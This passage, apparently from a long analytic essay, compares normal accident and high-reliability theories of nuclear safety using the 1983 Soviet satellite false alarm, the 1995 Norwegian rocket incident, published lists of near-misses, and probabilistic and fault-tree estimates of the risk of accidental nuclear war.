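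The findings also create a problem for Sagan's method. If employees soften their reports to protect colleagues, the files that Perrow and Sagan relied on are distorted too. Sagan reduced this risk by checking official reports against log books and interviews, as he did for the false warnings of 1962, but near-misses are especially hard to reconstruct this way. In his contribution to the symposium, which Mascini cites on this point, Sagan noted that questions about the lead-up to an event become more urgent when the event has done significant damage. After a false alarm that hurt nobody, employees can more easily leave awkward details out of their reports.

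Pidgeon (1997), in *The limits to safety?*, accepts that the politics of blame corrupt learning, but argues that political problems call for political solutions, and gives examples from aviation safety monitoring. If he is right, Sagan's point about interests is a reason to change who receives incident reports and what happens to the people who write them, rather than a reason to think that accidents are inevitable.

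### Why did the dispute stall?

Leveson and colleagues describe the debate as a contest of concepts and examples, with no agreed way to decide who is right. They ask whether a plane crash proves Perrow right, or whether the long fall in the number of crashes proves the Berkeley group right. Sagan's near-misses are just as ambiguous, since they can be read as evidence that the United States was lucky or that its defences against error worked well. Leveson and colleagues blame this mostly on vague definitions, but also on confusing science with engineering. Scientists have to take nature as it is, but engineers can choose how complex and how tightly coupled to make a system, so it makes little sense to ask whether accidents are inevitable in an entire industry.

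This explains well why the general question has no answer, but few people pursued the narrower questions that remained open to research. In 2021 Haavik listed the debate among those that had persisted "despite a lack of progress" and had stalled at a very early stage. He also reports, without endorsing them, less flattering explanations from other critics: that some authors cite normal accident theory only to show that they know the literature, and that safety research has become so bound up with business that scholars have a commercial reason to advertise their differences.

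Critics disagree about whether evidence could refute normal accident theory. Silvast and Kelman think it couldn't, while Hopkins thinks the theory is wrong in some crucial respects, which implies that evidence can count against it. They may be thinking of different parts of the theory. No safe record, however long, can disprove the claim that a system will eventually have an accident. But researchers can test Perrow's claims that backups often cause accidents and that no organisation can manage both complexity and tight coupling well. They can also test part of high-reliability theory by measuring an organisation's habits in advance and checking whether it has a lower accident rate than its peers.

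Several scholars tried to bring the theories together. In *Complexity, Tight–Coupling and Reliability*, Rijpma (1997) asked how complexity and coupling affect the methods that reliable organisations use, and how those methods affect complexity and coupling. This approach was promising because it replaced a choice between two theories with questions about particular methods. For example, whether a backup helps may depend on how much complexity it adds. By 2003 Rijpma was more pessimistic, and he titled a review of the debate "From Deadlock to Dead End".

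The political scientist Larry Heimann proposed a general theory of how agencies make reliable decisions and tested it on NASA's crewed space flights and the Food and Drug Administration's handling of new medicines, particularly for AIDS. Both cases are useful because the agencies can fail in two ways. A regulator may approve a dangerous drug or hold back one that would have saved lives, and NASA may launch an unsafe shuttle or cancel a safe flight. The always/never requirement creates the same difficulty in nuclear command. Describing an organization only as "reliable" obscures how it chooses between the two kinds of error.

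Samir Shrivastava, Karan Sonpar and Federica Pazzaglia made the most ambitious attempt at an answer in 2009, arguing that the theories seem to conflict because they describe accidents at different points in time. Three Mile Island can illustrate the idea. In the eighteen months before the accident, the manufacturer could have acted on its engineer's memo, and the habits the Berkeley group admired might have led it to do so. Once the valve had stuck and the instruments were misleading the operators, the plant was in the situation Perrow described.

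Perrow rejected the proposal. In their reply, Shrivastava and his colleagues list four objections. Perrow thought that the misuse of power inside organisations could explain some accidents, but that normal accidents came from the system's own characteristics and would happen whether or not people followed high-reliability practices. He also thought that complexity and coupling did not depend on when one looked at the system. Finally, he thought high-reliability theory could not explain normal accidents, so he wanted to keep his theory alongside others instead of merging it with them.

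Perrow's objection about time is the weakest of these. Complexity and coupling may be built into a chemical plant, but a nuclear force becomes more tightly coupled when it goes on alert, and Perrow had reported that air traffic control became less tightly coupled as its rules changed. His doubt that the reconciliation achieved much is stronger. Shrivastava and his colleagues acknowledged that adding time to the debate did not make either theory easier to refute. An organisation that has gone years without an accident still cannot tell from their scheme whether its good habits are working or the wrong failures have not yet happened together.

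## What does the Soviet satellite false alarm of 1983 show?

Most of the evidence in this debate is American, since Sagan worked from American archives and the Berkeley group studied American organisations. The best-known Soviet false alarm therefore helps test whether either theory applies to another state. Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, a new satellite system indicated that the United States had launched five missiles at the Soviet Union. The duty officer, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, told his superiors that the alarm was false. He later became famous as "the man who saved the world", and Chatham House cites his decision as a reason to keep people in charge of automated warning systems.

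The alarm came at a tense time. Yuri Andropov, the Soviet leader in 1983, had earlier headed the KGB. In a speech published by the National Security Archive (2018), he said that the KGB's "main objective" was not to miss an enemy's preparations for a nuclear strike. On 1 September 1983 a Soviet fighter pilot shot down a Korean airliner that had strayed into Soviet airspace, killing all 269 people on board. Ground controllers had mistaken it for an American surveillance aircraft.

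### How sunlight could look like a missile launch

The satellite system, called Oko ("eye"), looked for the heat of American ICBMs soon after launch. Its satellites looked across the Earth's edge, rather than down at the Earth as American warning satellites do, so that a rising missile would appear as a bright point against black space. Forden explains that this shallow angle also reduced false alarms, because sunlight reflected from clouds or snow had to pass through a lot of air to reach a satellite, and the air absorbed much of it.

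The Soviet Union also had practical reasons for this choice, according to *History and the Current Status of the Russian Early-Warning System* (Podvig, 2002), a study by a specialist in Russian nuclear forces. Its engineers lacked sensors that could pick out a missile against the Earth's surface, and a satellite in a fixed position above the United States would have been out of sight of Soviet ground stations. Oko's satellites instead flew elongated orbits, rising from about 600 km to 39,700 km twice a day. The satellite had to be less than about 12 degrees above the horizon, as seen from the missile when its engines burned out, or the missile would appear against the Earth. Each satellite was in position for about six hours a day, so constant coverage required at least four.

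In *False alarm, nuclear danger*, Forden, Podvig and Postol (2000) worked out what probably went wrong. When the alarm sounded, the missile fields around Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana lay on a straight line between the satellite Cosmos 1382 and the sun. Clouds normally scatter sunlight in every direction, but with this alignment near the equinox, high clouds could act as mirrors and send a far stronger flash towards the satellite, with less air above them to dim it. The sensor could have mistaken this flash for the hot gas from a rocket. Several clouds catching the light in turn would explain why the launches appeared one after another.

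Forden and his co-authors acknowledge that they are guessing about the clouds, but their explanation fits the Soviet investigation's reported finding that Oko's software had misread the signal in difficult lighting. Podvig (2025), in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*, takes this finding from a retired general's memoirs.

The military had formally accepted Oko for service only nine months earlier, after a decade of trouble. Of the first 13 satellites, launched between 1972 and 1979, seven worked for more than 100 days. The satellites also carried a device that destroyed them if they lost contact with the ground. It destroyed 11 of 31 before engineers removed it in 1983.

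### Petrov's decision

Petrov was at Oko's control centre, Serpukhov-15, south-west of Moscow. He was an engineer who had spent several weeks debugging the main computer, and he was on duty that night only because a colleague was ill. The computer reported one launch, then four more, and gave the warning its highest reliability rating.

His crew tested the equipment and software and found no fault. They could also look at pictures from the satellite's smaller telescopes. Podvig writes that this visual check did not confirm the launches, whereas Chatham House says poor weather made it impossible. The difference matters because a picture showing no missiles is evidence against an attack only if missiles would have been visible.

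In later interviews, Petrov gave several reasons for his doubts. His training had led him to expect a massive American first strike, so five missiles from one base made little sense. The system was new and had a record of faults. The high rating also bothered him, because he did not think the system could detect launches with that much certainty under the conditions. Radar had not confirmed the launches either, although this meant little in the first few minutes because Soviet radars could detect warheads only during roughly the last 15 minutes of flight.

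None of this was conclusive. Soviet leaders feared a surprise attack on their command posts, and a few missiles might have been enough for that. Petrov later put the odds that the attack was real at 50/50, but he telephoned higher headquarters and reported a false alarm.

### What later accounts changed

Almost no documents about Soviet nuclear accidents are available, so the story of the false alarm comes mainly from Petrov's interviews and the general's memoirs. *The feat of lieutenant colonel Petrov* (2020), published by the Russian institute PIR Center, traces the story's popularity in Western media to 1993.

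The alarm probably reached Petrov's superiors automatically. According to Podvig's 2025 account, the computer sent it to the headquarters of the early-warning army, the force that ran the satellites and radars, before Petrov called to say it was false. In NTI's *Russian systems show several missiles inbound from the United States*, he instead decides not to tell his superiors, and Forden also has him refusing to pass the alert on.

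Sources disagree about how much further the alarm went. Podvig thinks it reached the General Staff, the top military command, as other alarms did fairly regularly. *Soviet / Russian False Alarms*, an unsigned list published by GlobalSecurity, says it stayed within the early-warning system. Podvig's version is more credible because he explains his sources and Petrov remembered people calling him for information, but even Podvig writes only that the alarm "appears" to have reached the General Staff.

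Chatham House adds that Petrov checked other Oko satellites and that their readings matched the warning. This is hard to reconcile with the sunlight explanation, which depends on one satellite's exact position. Either the detail is mistaken or the accepted explanation of the alarm is incomplete.

### What if Petrov had confirmed the attack?

The claim that Petrov prevented a nuclear war assumes that Soviet leaders would have launched on warning. Most Western observers believed this was their plan. Podvig (2003) argues in *Russian Early-Warning System and Danger of Inadvertent Launch* that they were mistaken. The Soviet Union had no radars far enough forward to give its leaders time for such a decision, and its satellites did not add enough time to allow one. It planned to absorb an attack and retaliate with whatever survived. In the early 1980s it began preparing to fire while an attack was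 still under way, but only after nuclear weapons had exploded on its territory.

The table follows the path of a confirmed warning, based on Podvig's description.

| Stage | What could have exposed the error |
|---|---|
| Petrov's satellite centre | The crew's knowledge of the equipment and the visual picture |
| Early-warning army headquarters | Data from the radars, which other units of the same army ran |
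| Air Defence Forces headquarters | A further assessment of the same data |
| General Staff | Another assessment before contacting the leadership |
| Political and military leaders, in a conference call | Doubts about such a small attack |
| Leaders again, after a "preliminary command" | The absence of nuclear explosions |

The preliminary command was the most drastic step the leaders were likely to take before an explosion. In peacetime, Soviet forces were physically unable to carry out a launch order. The preliminary command removed that block but did not order a launch. The leaders could still have decided against retaliating even if a missile had landed.

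The three command posts above Petrov provided less protection than three independent checks would have, because they would all have seen the same satellite data, along with an expert's assurance that it was real. The radars, which sunlight could not set off, were a much better check. They had gaps and might have missed a small attack, but about halfway through the missiles' supposed flight, the lack of any radar detection would have given officers another reason to doubt the alarm.

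Soviet leaders also had little to lose by waiting. Five missiles could not have destroyed their ability to retaliate, so the military had accepted that its warning system might miss a small attack.

Podvig concludes that officers would probably have recognised the alarm as false without Petrov, and that the danger is "somewhat exaggerated". In 2000, he and his co-authors had called the incident "all but disastrous". The later judgement has better support, because it rests on a detailed account of how Soviet command worked. But it assumes that leaders would have followed their usual procedure on a night when they might have believed an attack was coming. Even a preliminary command would have been dangerous, because it would have removed a physical barrier to launch during a period of high tension. Petrov's report made that command less likely. He probably prevented a dangerous situation from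 getting worse, but there is no evidence that he stopped a launch.

### Two readings of the alarm

Normal accident theory explains the beginning of the incident well. The designers had chosen a shallow viewing angle partly to prevent false alarms from reflected sunlight, but on one night that angle made a rare reflection much stronger. The crew could not find the cause, and the equipment's self-tests did not help. The reliability rating was misleading in much the same way as the valve light at Three Mile Island. It was based on the computer's own analysis, so it could not help Petrov if that analysis was wrong.

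But the designers may have been able to foresee the problem. Podvig explained in a 2002 study that Oko's orbits allowed several satellites to watch the missile fields at once, which reduced the risk that sunlight, direct or reflected from clouds, would blind them all. This suggests the designers knew clouds could reflect sunlight into a sensor. They seem to have worried that the glare would hide a real launch and overlooked that it could look like one. Forden finds it hard to know whether the effect was completely unexpected. If more testing would have revealed it, the alarm was a preventable design mistake, which is weaker evidence for Perrow's theory than an interaction nobody could have anticipated.

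The end of the incident fits high-reliability theory better. Petrov knew the equipment well, considered more than one explanation and could contradict the computer. His superiors then passed his assessment up the chain. This is close to the deference to expertise that Weick and his colleagues admired.

A supporter of Perrow could answer that Petrov was on duty by luck. Blair, who met Petrov, thought his training had not conditioned him to tick boxes and accept a computer's judgement as final, which implies that another officer might have done so. An earlier incident suggests that other officers shared his scepticism. In the mid-1970s a technical fault sent about thirty command centres of the Soviet missile forces an order to go on combat alert. Podvig reports that only one obeyed, while the others recognised the mistake. Ignoring a strange order is easier than dismissing a missile warning,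 but the incident makes it less likely that the outcome in 1983 depended on one unusual man.

However, Soviet operators distrusted their warning system because it often went wrong. This fits poorly with high-reliability theory, because it is very different from a well-run organisation training its staff to question good equipment. Podvig counts the system's poor reliability among the things that reduced the danger. A better system could have been more dangerous on the rare occasions when it failed, because officers would have been more likely to believe it.

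### Blame and repairs

Investigators examined Petrov's conduct that night. Forden and colleagues report that he believed they wanted to blame human error rather than admit that the military had rushed flawed equipment into service. He received no decoration for his decision. In 2004 he said that honouring him would have meant blaming someone else, especially the prominent scientists who had received billions to build the system.

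Petrov's treatment closely resembles what Sagan predicted about blame. An aircraft carrier crew would probably have praised a sailor who caught such an error. But the only evidence for the investigators' motives is Petrov's own belief, and they reportedly blamed the software. The organisation apparently identified the real fault, even if it treated Petrov badly. It also kept the alarm secret from the public for about a decade, far longer than American officials kept their false alarms of 1979 and 1980 secret.

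The repairs are harder to judge. In May 1984 another satellite reached a fixed position over the Atlantic, where it could watch the same missile fields. Forden and colleagues see this as a response to the false alarm, because a reflection that triggered a false detection by one satellite would miss another in a different place. However, the Soviet Union had registered that position with the international telecommunications authority in 1981, with operations due to start in 1982, so the satellite may have been a delayed part of an existing plan. Forden and colleagues also report that Oko's hardware and software were later changed to filter out such reflections, which is clearer evidence of learning.

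The extra viewpoint also depended on continued funding. The satellite in the fixed position stopped working in March 1999, and Russia did not launch a replacement until August 2001. RAND describes a hypothetical crisis in which Russia loses this backup and has only one satellite watching the northern United States. Russia then cannot tell at once whether a flash is a missile or sunlight on high clouds.

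### Do Sagan's findings apply to the Soviet Union?

Two less famous alarms are better evidence for Sagan than Petrov's. On 13 January 1978, during a visit by a senior Communist Party official, the commander of a Soviet radar site ran its live computer in training mode without telling his superiors. The computer generated a warning of a missile attack from China, which reached the General Staff. The early-warning army cancelled the alarm about seven minutes before the supposed missiles were due to land. In March 1979 a test trajectory for an American missile was also mistaken for a real one. NORAD had a false alarm from simulated data eight months later. Both superpowers ran tests on equipment they were also using to detect an attack, and both repeated the mistake, so the problem was evidently not peculiar to American organisations.

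Although the Soviet Union lost three nuclear-armed submarines at sea, other American dangers had no close Soviet counterpart. Podvig finds no sign that Soviet bombers ever patrolled with nuclear weapons, so an accident like the crash near Thule could not have happened in the same way. These differences came from decisions about how to operate the weapons, which supports the view that governments can remove some hazards instead of just managing them.

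The Soviet record is too thin for a test like Sagan's. Podvig is fairly confident that the most serious Soviet incidents are known, but he cannot say whether the institutions learned from them. His confidence is also hard to check, because his list would omit any incident that nobody wrote about in a memoir.

The strongest protection in 1983 was probably the Soviet plan to wait for nuclear explosions before retaliating. This supports Perrow's advice to loosen the coupling in dangerous systems, although the Soviet Union adopted the plan for military and geographical reasons. Since 2020, Russia's official nuclear doctrine has allowed it to use nuclear weapons when it receives "reliable data" that ballistic missiles are on their way. Podvig suspects that the procedures have changed little and that the wording may be meant to keep opponents guessing. If Russia has moved to launch on warning,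 an officer in Petrov's position would have much less protection against his own mistakes.

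## What did later lists of nuclear near-misses add?

Since Sagan published *The Limits of Safety* in 1993, several writers have collected nuclear incidents from other countries and later years.

Alan Phillips compiled an early list for the Nuclear Age Peace Foundation in 1998. The journalist Eric Schlosser told the history of American weapon accidents in *Command and Control* (2013). Lewis, Williams and colleagues described cases of near nuclear use in *Too Close for Comfort* (2014), written for Chatham House. Borrie reprinted their table in a paper the same year and interpreted it using Perrow's and Sagan's ideas. *Close Calls with Nuclear Weapons* (2015) is a short fact sheet from the Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group.

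| List | Aim | Main sources | What it includes | Number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phillips | Abolish nuclear weapons | Sagan's book and older published works | Mishaps that might have started a war | 20, from 1956 to 1980 |
| Schlosser | Tell the history of American weapon safety | Government records, many released on request | Accidents with American weapons | Thousands |
| Lewis and colleagues | Show that the risk is higher than most people think | Declassified documents, testimony, interviews | Near use through misjudgement | 13, from 1962 to 2002 |
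| Borrie | Question whether deterrence is safe | Sagan, Schlosser, Lewis and colleagues | The same cases | The same 13 |
| Union of Concerned Scientists | Take missiles off high alert | Mostly Schlosser, Sagan and official reports | Errors and faults that weakened safeguards | 12, from 1960 to 2010 |

The numbers differ mainly because the lists cover different things. Lewis and colleagues looked for cases in which somebody considered using nuclear weapons and nearly did so through misjudgement or misperception. They left out weapon accidents. They also left out the Berlin crisis of 1961 because they thought each side had been hedging against the other rather than misreading it. Chatham House's shorter version, *12 Times We Came Close to Using Nuclear Weapons* (Lewis and Aghlani, 2016), has one fewer case.

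### New countries and later incidents

Schlosser's research showed how narrow the safety margin had been in some weapon accidents. In January 1961 a B-52 lost a wing over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and two four-megaton bombs fell to the ground. The crash defeated five of the six safety devices on one bomb. In 1980, near Damascus, Arkansas, a technician dropped a tool that pierced the skin of a Titan II missile. Fuel leaked and the missile exploded, but its warhead did not detonate.

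Lewis and colleagues added cases from the Soviet Union, Russia and South Asia. During the attempted coup of August 1991, the plotters isolated the Soviet president, Mikhail Gorbachev, and took the briefcase he needed to authorise a nuclear launch. He was without it for about three days, and coup leaders held the other two briefcases. Nuclear commanders later said they had never been in danger of losing control of the weapons. Neither theory covers this kind of danger well, because both assume somebody is clearly in charge of the organisation. Sagan later studied the problem with Pauly in *The Conundrum of Close Calls*, which presents evidence of times when political instability threatened nuclear test sites, weapons in transit and deployed weapons.

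In 1999 Pakistani troops and militants crossed the line that divides Kashmir, near Kargil, and fought Indian forces there. President Bill Clinton told Pakistan's prime minister, Nawaz Sharif, that Pakistan's military was preparing its nuclear weapons. Sharif later said he had not known this. If so, he knew even less about his own forces than Kennedy did in 1962. But Sharif had a strong motive to blame the army chief, Pervez Musharraf, who overthrew him a few months later. Musharraf insisted that Sharif had known all about the Kargil operation.

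Two later American incidents are more useful for comparing the theories. In August 2007, crews at Minot Air Force Base in North Dakota mistakenly loaded six nuclear-armed cruise missiles onto a B-52, which flew them to Louisiana. The Air Force did not notice for 36 hours. Somebody had changed the plan for moving the missiles without recording the change, and the crew that collected them did not check properly for warheads. Three other groups should then have checked, but none did. Sagan's idea of social shirking would predict this, though the crews may have skipped the checks out of habit. The incident supports Perrow less, because it involved ordinary carelessness and no mysterious interaction between parts.

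The second incident, in October 2010, is closer to what Perrow described, because one small fault removed a safeguard from a whole squadron. A launch control centre in Wyoming lost contact with 50 nuclear-armed missiles for almost an hour because of a badly installed circuit card. Blair pointed out that the launch centres could not have detected or cancelled an unauthorised launch during that time.

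### The Norwegian rocket of 1995

The most famous incident since the end of the Cold War occurred on 25 January 1995, when Norwegian and American scientists launched a Black Brant XII research rocket from Andøya, an island off northern Norway, to study the northern lights. The rocket was much larger than Norway's earlier ones, and on radar at Olenegorsk, in Russia, it looked like a Trident missile from an American submarine. One missile could not have destroyed Russia's forces, but Russian officers feared that a high-altitude nuclear explosion might blind their radars just before a larger attack.

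Norway had sent Russia notice of the launch in a letter dated 21 December. It gave the launch site, the areas where parts of the rocket would fall, and a period of almost four weeks, because the date depended on the weather. The radar crew never heard about it. Accounts disagree over whether the letter was lost in the post, stopped at the Russian Foreign Ministry, or got no further than the Defence Ministry. Officials may also have read it and seen nothing unusual, since there had been more than 600 launches from Andøya. Chatham House adds that the Soviet-American agreement on giving notice of missile launches did not cover scientific rockets.

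The radars tracked the rocket, and within minutes officers could see that it was not heading for Russia. Satellites watching the American missile fields detected no launches.

Events in Moscow are much less clear. President Boris Yeltsin announced the next day that he had used his nuclear briefcase for the first time and had followed the rocket's path with his defence minister and generals. Peter Pry, a former CIA official, called this "the single most dangerous moment of the nuclear missile age". In the Union of Concerned Scientists' version, Russian nuclear forces went on full alert and Yeltsin retrieved launch codes to prepare for retaliation.

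Russia Matters' *This Week in History* (2020) includes both such accounts and more sceptical ones. Nikolai Sokov, a former Russian diplomat, wrote that the warning automatically activated Yeltsin's briefcase but reportedly never reached the crews at missile bases. Podvig thinks the warning probably did not reach Yeltsin that day, and finds it plausible that officials staged the briefcase scene for him the next day. Their possible motives were that the war in Chechnya was making Russia look weak, and that the services running the warning system wanted to stop the missile forces from taking over parts of it.

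Podvig also sees no way that the incident could have led to a launch, because Russia still followed the Soviet practice of waiting for nuclear explosions before launching. He rated its danger at about 3 out of 10.

Podvig is more convincing than Pry on the chance of a launch, because he explains how the system worked instead of relying on a politician's boast. But the people who assured him that the incident was not serious knew the Russian system and may have wanted to defend it. A 2005 memo from PONARS Eurasia, an academic network, noted that Russia had never officially disclosed the details. In 2014 Lewis and colleagues wrote that Yeltsin learned of the launch within minutes. More than 25 years after the event, Chatham House was less sure, and thought he might have become involved at once, later that day or only afterwards.

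The Russian military said the incident showed its system working properly, because officers stopped the alarm in time. This fairly describes how the incident ended, which high-reliability theory explains well, but how it began fits Sagan's account better. As with the test launch that alarmed Moorestown in 1962, somebody had the information that would have prevented the false alarm, but it did not reach the people watching the radar.

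Russia may have learned from this. The Jamestown Foundation's *Norwegian Missile Launch a “Routine” Event This Time* reports that four years later Russian sensors detected another Norwegian research rocket and confirmed it was harmless. But Chatham House found that Norway and Russia still had no equivalent of the centres that Washington and Moscow use to notify each other of launches.

### Prudence or luck?

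In *On the brink*, Tertrais (2017) reviews 37 alleged nuclear crises and 12 technical incidents. He argues that most were far from causing a war and that the people in charge of nuclear weapons have, with rare exceptions, been careful. He had earlier written the paper *In Defense of Deterrence*, so he had a position to protect, as did the campaigners who compiled the lists.

*Too Close for Comfort*, which the political scientist Benoît Pelopidas co-wrote in 2014, argued that the world had been lucky, that individuals had often prevented disaster by disobeying protocol, and that secrecy might be hiding more cases. *The unbearable lightness of luck*, a later work by Pelopidas, argues that overconfidence in controlling nuclear weapons is itself dangerous and that people have failed to learn from past crises.

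The two sides disagree less about what happened than about how to describe it. When an officer breaks the rules to stop a false alarm, Tertrais can credit the officer's good judgement, while Pelopidas can reply that the government that wrote those rules was lucky to have that officer on duty. One way to separate prudence from luck is to ask whether the organisation had arranged for the caution. In November 1979 it had, because comparing the displays with the satellites and radars was the officers' job, and their replacements would probably have done the same. But nobody had arranged for Arkhipov to be on B-59 rather than on one of the other three submarines.

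Tertrais is probably right about the typical event on these lists. Even the Union of Concerned Scientists, which wants governments to worry more, says that many past incidents involved only one or two failures and were not serious risks in themselves. But a single exception could start a nuclear war, and the Union's main concern is that such faults are common enough for several to occur together during a crisis.

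Secrecy does not clearly support Pelopidas's argument, because the hidden incidents may include some worse than any we know about but probably also include many that officers handled easily. Lewis and colleagues concede that the number of known cases may be small either because governments hid the rest or because there were few serious incidents to find.

### What is wrong with the lists?

The lists count each incident as one entry, however dangerous it was. The table in *Too Close for Comfort* gives the Norwegian rocket the same weight as the 2001–2002 confrontation, when India and Pakistan kept a million soldiers at high readiness for ten months. Weak cases make the total look more alarming, which helps normal accident theory.

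The lists also share sources. Phillips relied heavily on Sagan, the Union of Concerned Scientists on Schlosser and Sagan, and Borrie on Lewis and colleagues. The lists may agree only because they draw on the same account, much as several telephone routes failed together in 1961 because they all ran through one relay station.

Mistakes spread in this way, and details change in the retelling. NTI dates the Norwegian rocket to June 1995 and says Yeltsin's advisers placed a button on his desk. The Union of Concerned Scientists still blames the alarm of November 1979 on a technician who loaded a training tape, although investigators never established that. Phillips also disagrees with Lewis and colleagues, by 20 days, about when in November 1962 the CIA received a false signal of a Soviet attack. The agency had arranged the signal with Oleg Penkovsky, its spy in Moscow, whom the Soviet authorities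 had already arrested. Wrong dates do not favour either theory, but retelling tends to add drama, which favours normal accident theory.

Secrecy usually makes organisations look more reliable than they are, and it makes open governments look worse than secretive ones. Lewis and colleagues found no reported case of near use in China, but warned readers not to take this as a sign of safety. Even democracies can be slow to admit what happened. When British and French missile submarines collided in the Atlantic in February 2009, the French Defence Ministry first said that its submarine had hit an object in the water, probably a container. New accounts continue to fill gaps. Podvig's 2025 history includes the Soviet false alarm of January 1978, which is not among the 13 cases in *Too Close for Comfort*.

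But missing records can make an incident seem more dangerous than it was. In November 1983, NATO rehearsed the use of nuclear weapons in an exercise called Able Archer, and Soviet air forces in Eastern Europe raised their alert level. Some accounts conclude that Moscow feared a real attack. An officer of the Soviet General Staff later said nobody at its headquarters had believed an attack was imminent. Historians cannot settle whether Moscow feared an attack without the Soviet leadership's records.

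Finally, the lists leave out the alerts that caused no trouble. Of the thousands of American warning conferences that Hart and Goldwater counted, only four went past the first level, and those are the ones likely to appear on a list. Leaving out the rest hides most of the evidence for high-reliability theory, although an expected test launch is much easier to handle correctly than a screen full of incoming missiles.

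Scouras, who studies how to assess the risk of nuclear war, still considers close calls a necessary guide to the future, but an incomplete and uncertain one. He recommends revisiting old cases as new sources become available, which can change the assessment in either direction. Testimony that emerged after 1993 made the B-59 incident more alarming, while later research made the Norwegian rocket incident less so.

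## Can near-misses tell us how likely an accidental war is?

Any estimate has to be consistent with there having been no accidental nuclear war in the roughly 75 years since the Soviet Union became the second country with nuclear weapons. Surgeons face a similar problem when they want to know how likely a particular disaster is after many operations without one. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends using about 3/*n* as the 95 per cent upper limit on an event's probability after *n* trials without it.

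For 75 years, that limit is 4 per cent a year. At a constant annual risk of 4 per cent, the chance of 75 years without a war would be 0.96^75, or about 5 per cent, so a higher risk is hard to reconcile with the record. This limit excludes very little, because a 4 per cent risk would mean a war every 25 years on average, and every lower risk fits the record better.

The limit is also not a best estimate, which requires a statistician to start with a view of which risks are plausible and then adjust it for the safe years. If every yearly risk from 0 to 100 per cent starts out equally plausible, 75 safe years bring the average estimate down to 1.3 per cent. Another standard "neutral" starting point gives 0.7 per cent. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns about such conflicts and advises using whatever other information exists.

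These calculations also assume that the risk stays the same over time. Borrie uses the writer Nassim Taleb's example of a turkey that grows more confident with every feeding until just before Thanksgiving. More feedings would not have helped the turkey judge its risk, because the danger was concentrated on one day.

### What do the near-misses add?

Near-misses are one source of other information. Suppose that each of the 13 incidents on the Chatham House list had the same independent chance of ending in war:

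| Chance of war per incident | Chance of surviving all 13 | Average yearly risk over 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 98.7% | 0.02% |
| 1% | 88% | 0.2% |
| 5% | 51% | 0.9% |
| 20% | 5.5% | 3.5% |

Survival was about nine times as likely if each incident had a 5 per cent chance of starting a war as if each had a 20 per cent chance. Someone who had considered the two figures equally plausible should now give the lower one a probability of about 90 per cent. But this does not show that the system is safe, because even the lower figure implies a risk of almost 1 per cent a year.

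The same calculation can expose exaggerated estimates of risk. *What Are the Odds?* (Lundgren 2013) reports that Phillips guessed the two superpowers had about 40 mishaps between them, each with a 1 per cent or perhaps even a 10 per cent chance of causing a nuclear war. The chance of getting through all 40 without a nuclear war would have been 67 per cent at the lower figure but 1.5 per cent at the higher one, so 10 per cent is hard to believe for a typical mishap.

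Past incidents can be counted, but theorists on the two sides disagree about how likely each was to end in war. A high-reliability theorist thinks the checks that stopped a false alarm would nearly always do so again, and would choose a low probability, near the top of the table. A normal accident theorist thinks another fault could easily have defeated those checks, and would choose a higher probability. The calculation converts either estimate into a yearly risk but does not show which is right.

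People who lived through the same crisis disagreed just as widely. Kennedy reportedly put the odds of war in October 1962 at between one in three and even, while Bundy put them at one in 100. The peaceful outcome is only weak evidence for Bundy's figure, because peace was at most twice as likely under his estimate as under Kennedy's.

Engineers have a way to learn more from accidents that stopped early. In *Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, the cryptographer Martin Hellman illustrates it with Concorde, the supersonic airliner, which had no fatal crash until July 2000, when a tyre burst, ruptured a fuel tank and started a fire that brought the aircraft down. Concorde's tyres had been failing at least ten times as often as those of slower airliners, and more than a tenth of the failures had pierced a fuel tank. An analyst could have combined these figures with data on fires in other aircraft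 to identify the danger before the crash.

Nuclear warning also has plenty of data on the early steps, but no other system provides good data on the last step, a leader's decision to launch. Hellman suggests using war games and pre-nuclear failures of deterrence. These are poor substitutes, because players in a war game know that nobody will die, and the leaders of 1914 did not face destruction within the hour.

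### The fault-tree model

A fault tree works backwards from an accident to the combinations of events that could cause it. Barrett, Baum and Hostetler (2013), in *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War*, built one for a war in which American or Russian leaders launch missiles because of a false warning. Three kinds of event can start the process:

- A serious false alarm leads to a threat assessment conference.
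- During a crisis, officers fail to explain a lesser alarm before the time for a decision runs out.
- Terrorists set off a nuclear explosion that looks like an attack by the other country.

For war to follow, the warning must then reach a missile attack conference, and the leaders must decide to launch. The model multiplies the yearly rate of each kind of warning by the chance of each later step, then adds the results:

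rate of war = Σ (rate of warning × chance it reaches the leaders × chance they launch)

The main inputs come from the preprint and from Barrett and colleagues' *Appendix and Supplement* (2013):

| Input | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| First-level conferences | 43 to 255 a year | American figures for 1977–1983 |
| Threat assessment conferences | None or two a year | The same figures |
| Chance of a major crisis | 0 to 6% a year, most likely 2% | One to three crises in 50 years |
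| Length of a crisis | 13 to 30 days | The crisis of 1962 |
| Chance that leaders launch in calm times | One in three on average | One case, the Norwegian rocket |
| Chance that leaders launch in a crisis | Anywhere from 0 to 100% | No cases |

Barrett and colleagues ran the model with 10,000 random combinations of such values. In the preprint, the average risk was 2 per cent a year and the median 0.9 per cent, but 90 per cent of the results fell between 0.02 and 7 per cent, a 350-fold range. They advise readers to give more weight to the ranges and trends than to any single figure.

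The model's estimate for calm periods depends heavily on how it treats events that have never happened, as a rough version of the calculation shows. The American figures average 0.86 serious false alarms a year, or about 32 over the 37 years the model covers. If none of the 32 reached a missile attack conference, the model's rule gives the next one an average chance of 1 in 34 of reaching one. Multiplying 0.86 by 1/34 and by the one-in-three chance of a launch gives about 0.8 per cent a year, close to the full model's figure for calm periods.

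If there had been half as many alarms, the estimated chance that each would reach the leaders would rise to about 1 in 18, because there would be fewer past successes to count, and the answer would still be 0.8 per cent. Barrett and colleagues found a similar effect in the full model. The calm-time estimate therefore largely restates the survival record and would hardly change if the military greatly reduced its false alarms.

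The model counts the Norwegian rocket incident as one occasion on which a leader considered launching and did not. If Podvig is right that the warning probably never reached Yeltsin, the incident should be removed from the count. The average chance of a launch would then rise from one in three to one in two, even though the incident itself would look less dangerous.

The model also assumes that Russian procedures are roughly equivalent to American ones and that both countries might launch on warning. Podvig's account of the Soviet plan to wait for nuclear explosions suggests that these assumptions overstate the Russian part of the risk, at least for the Cold War. But the model omits many possible failures, which would make its total too low.

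### Why crises dominate the result

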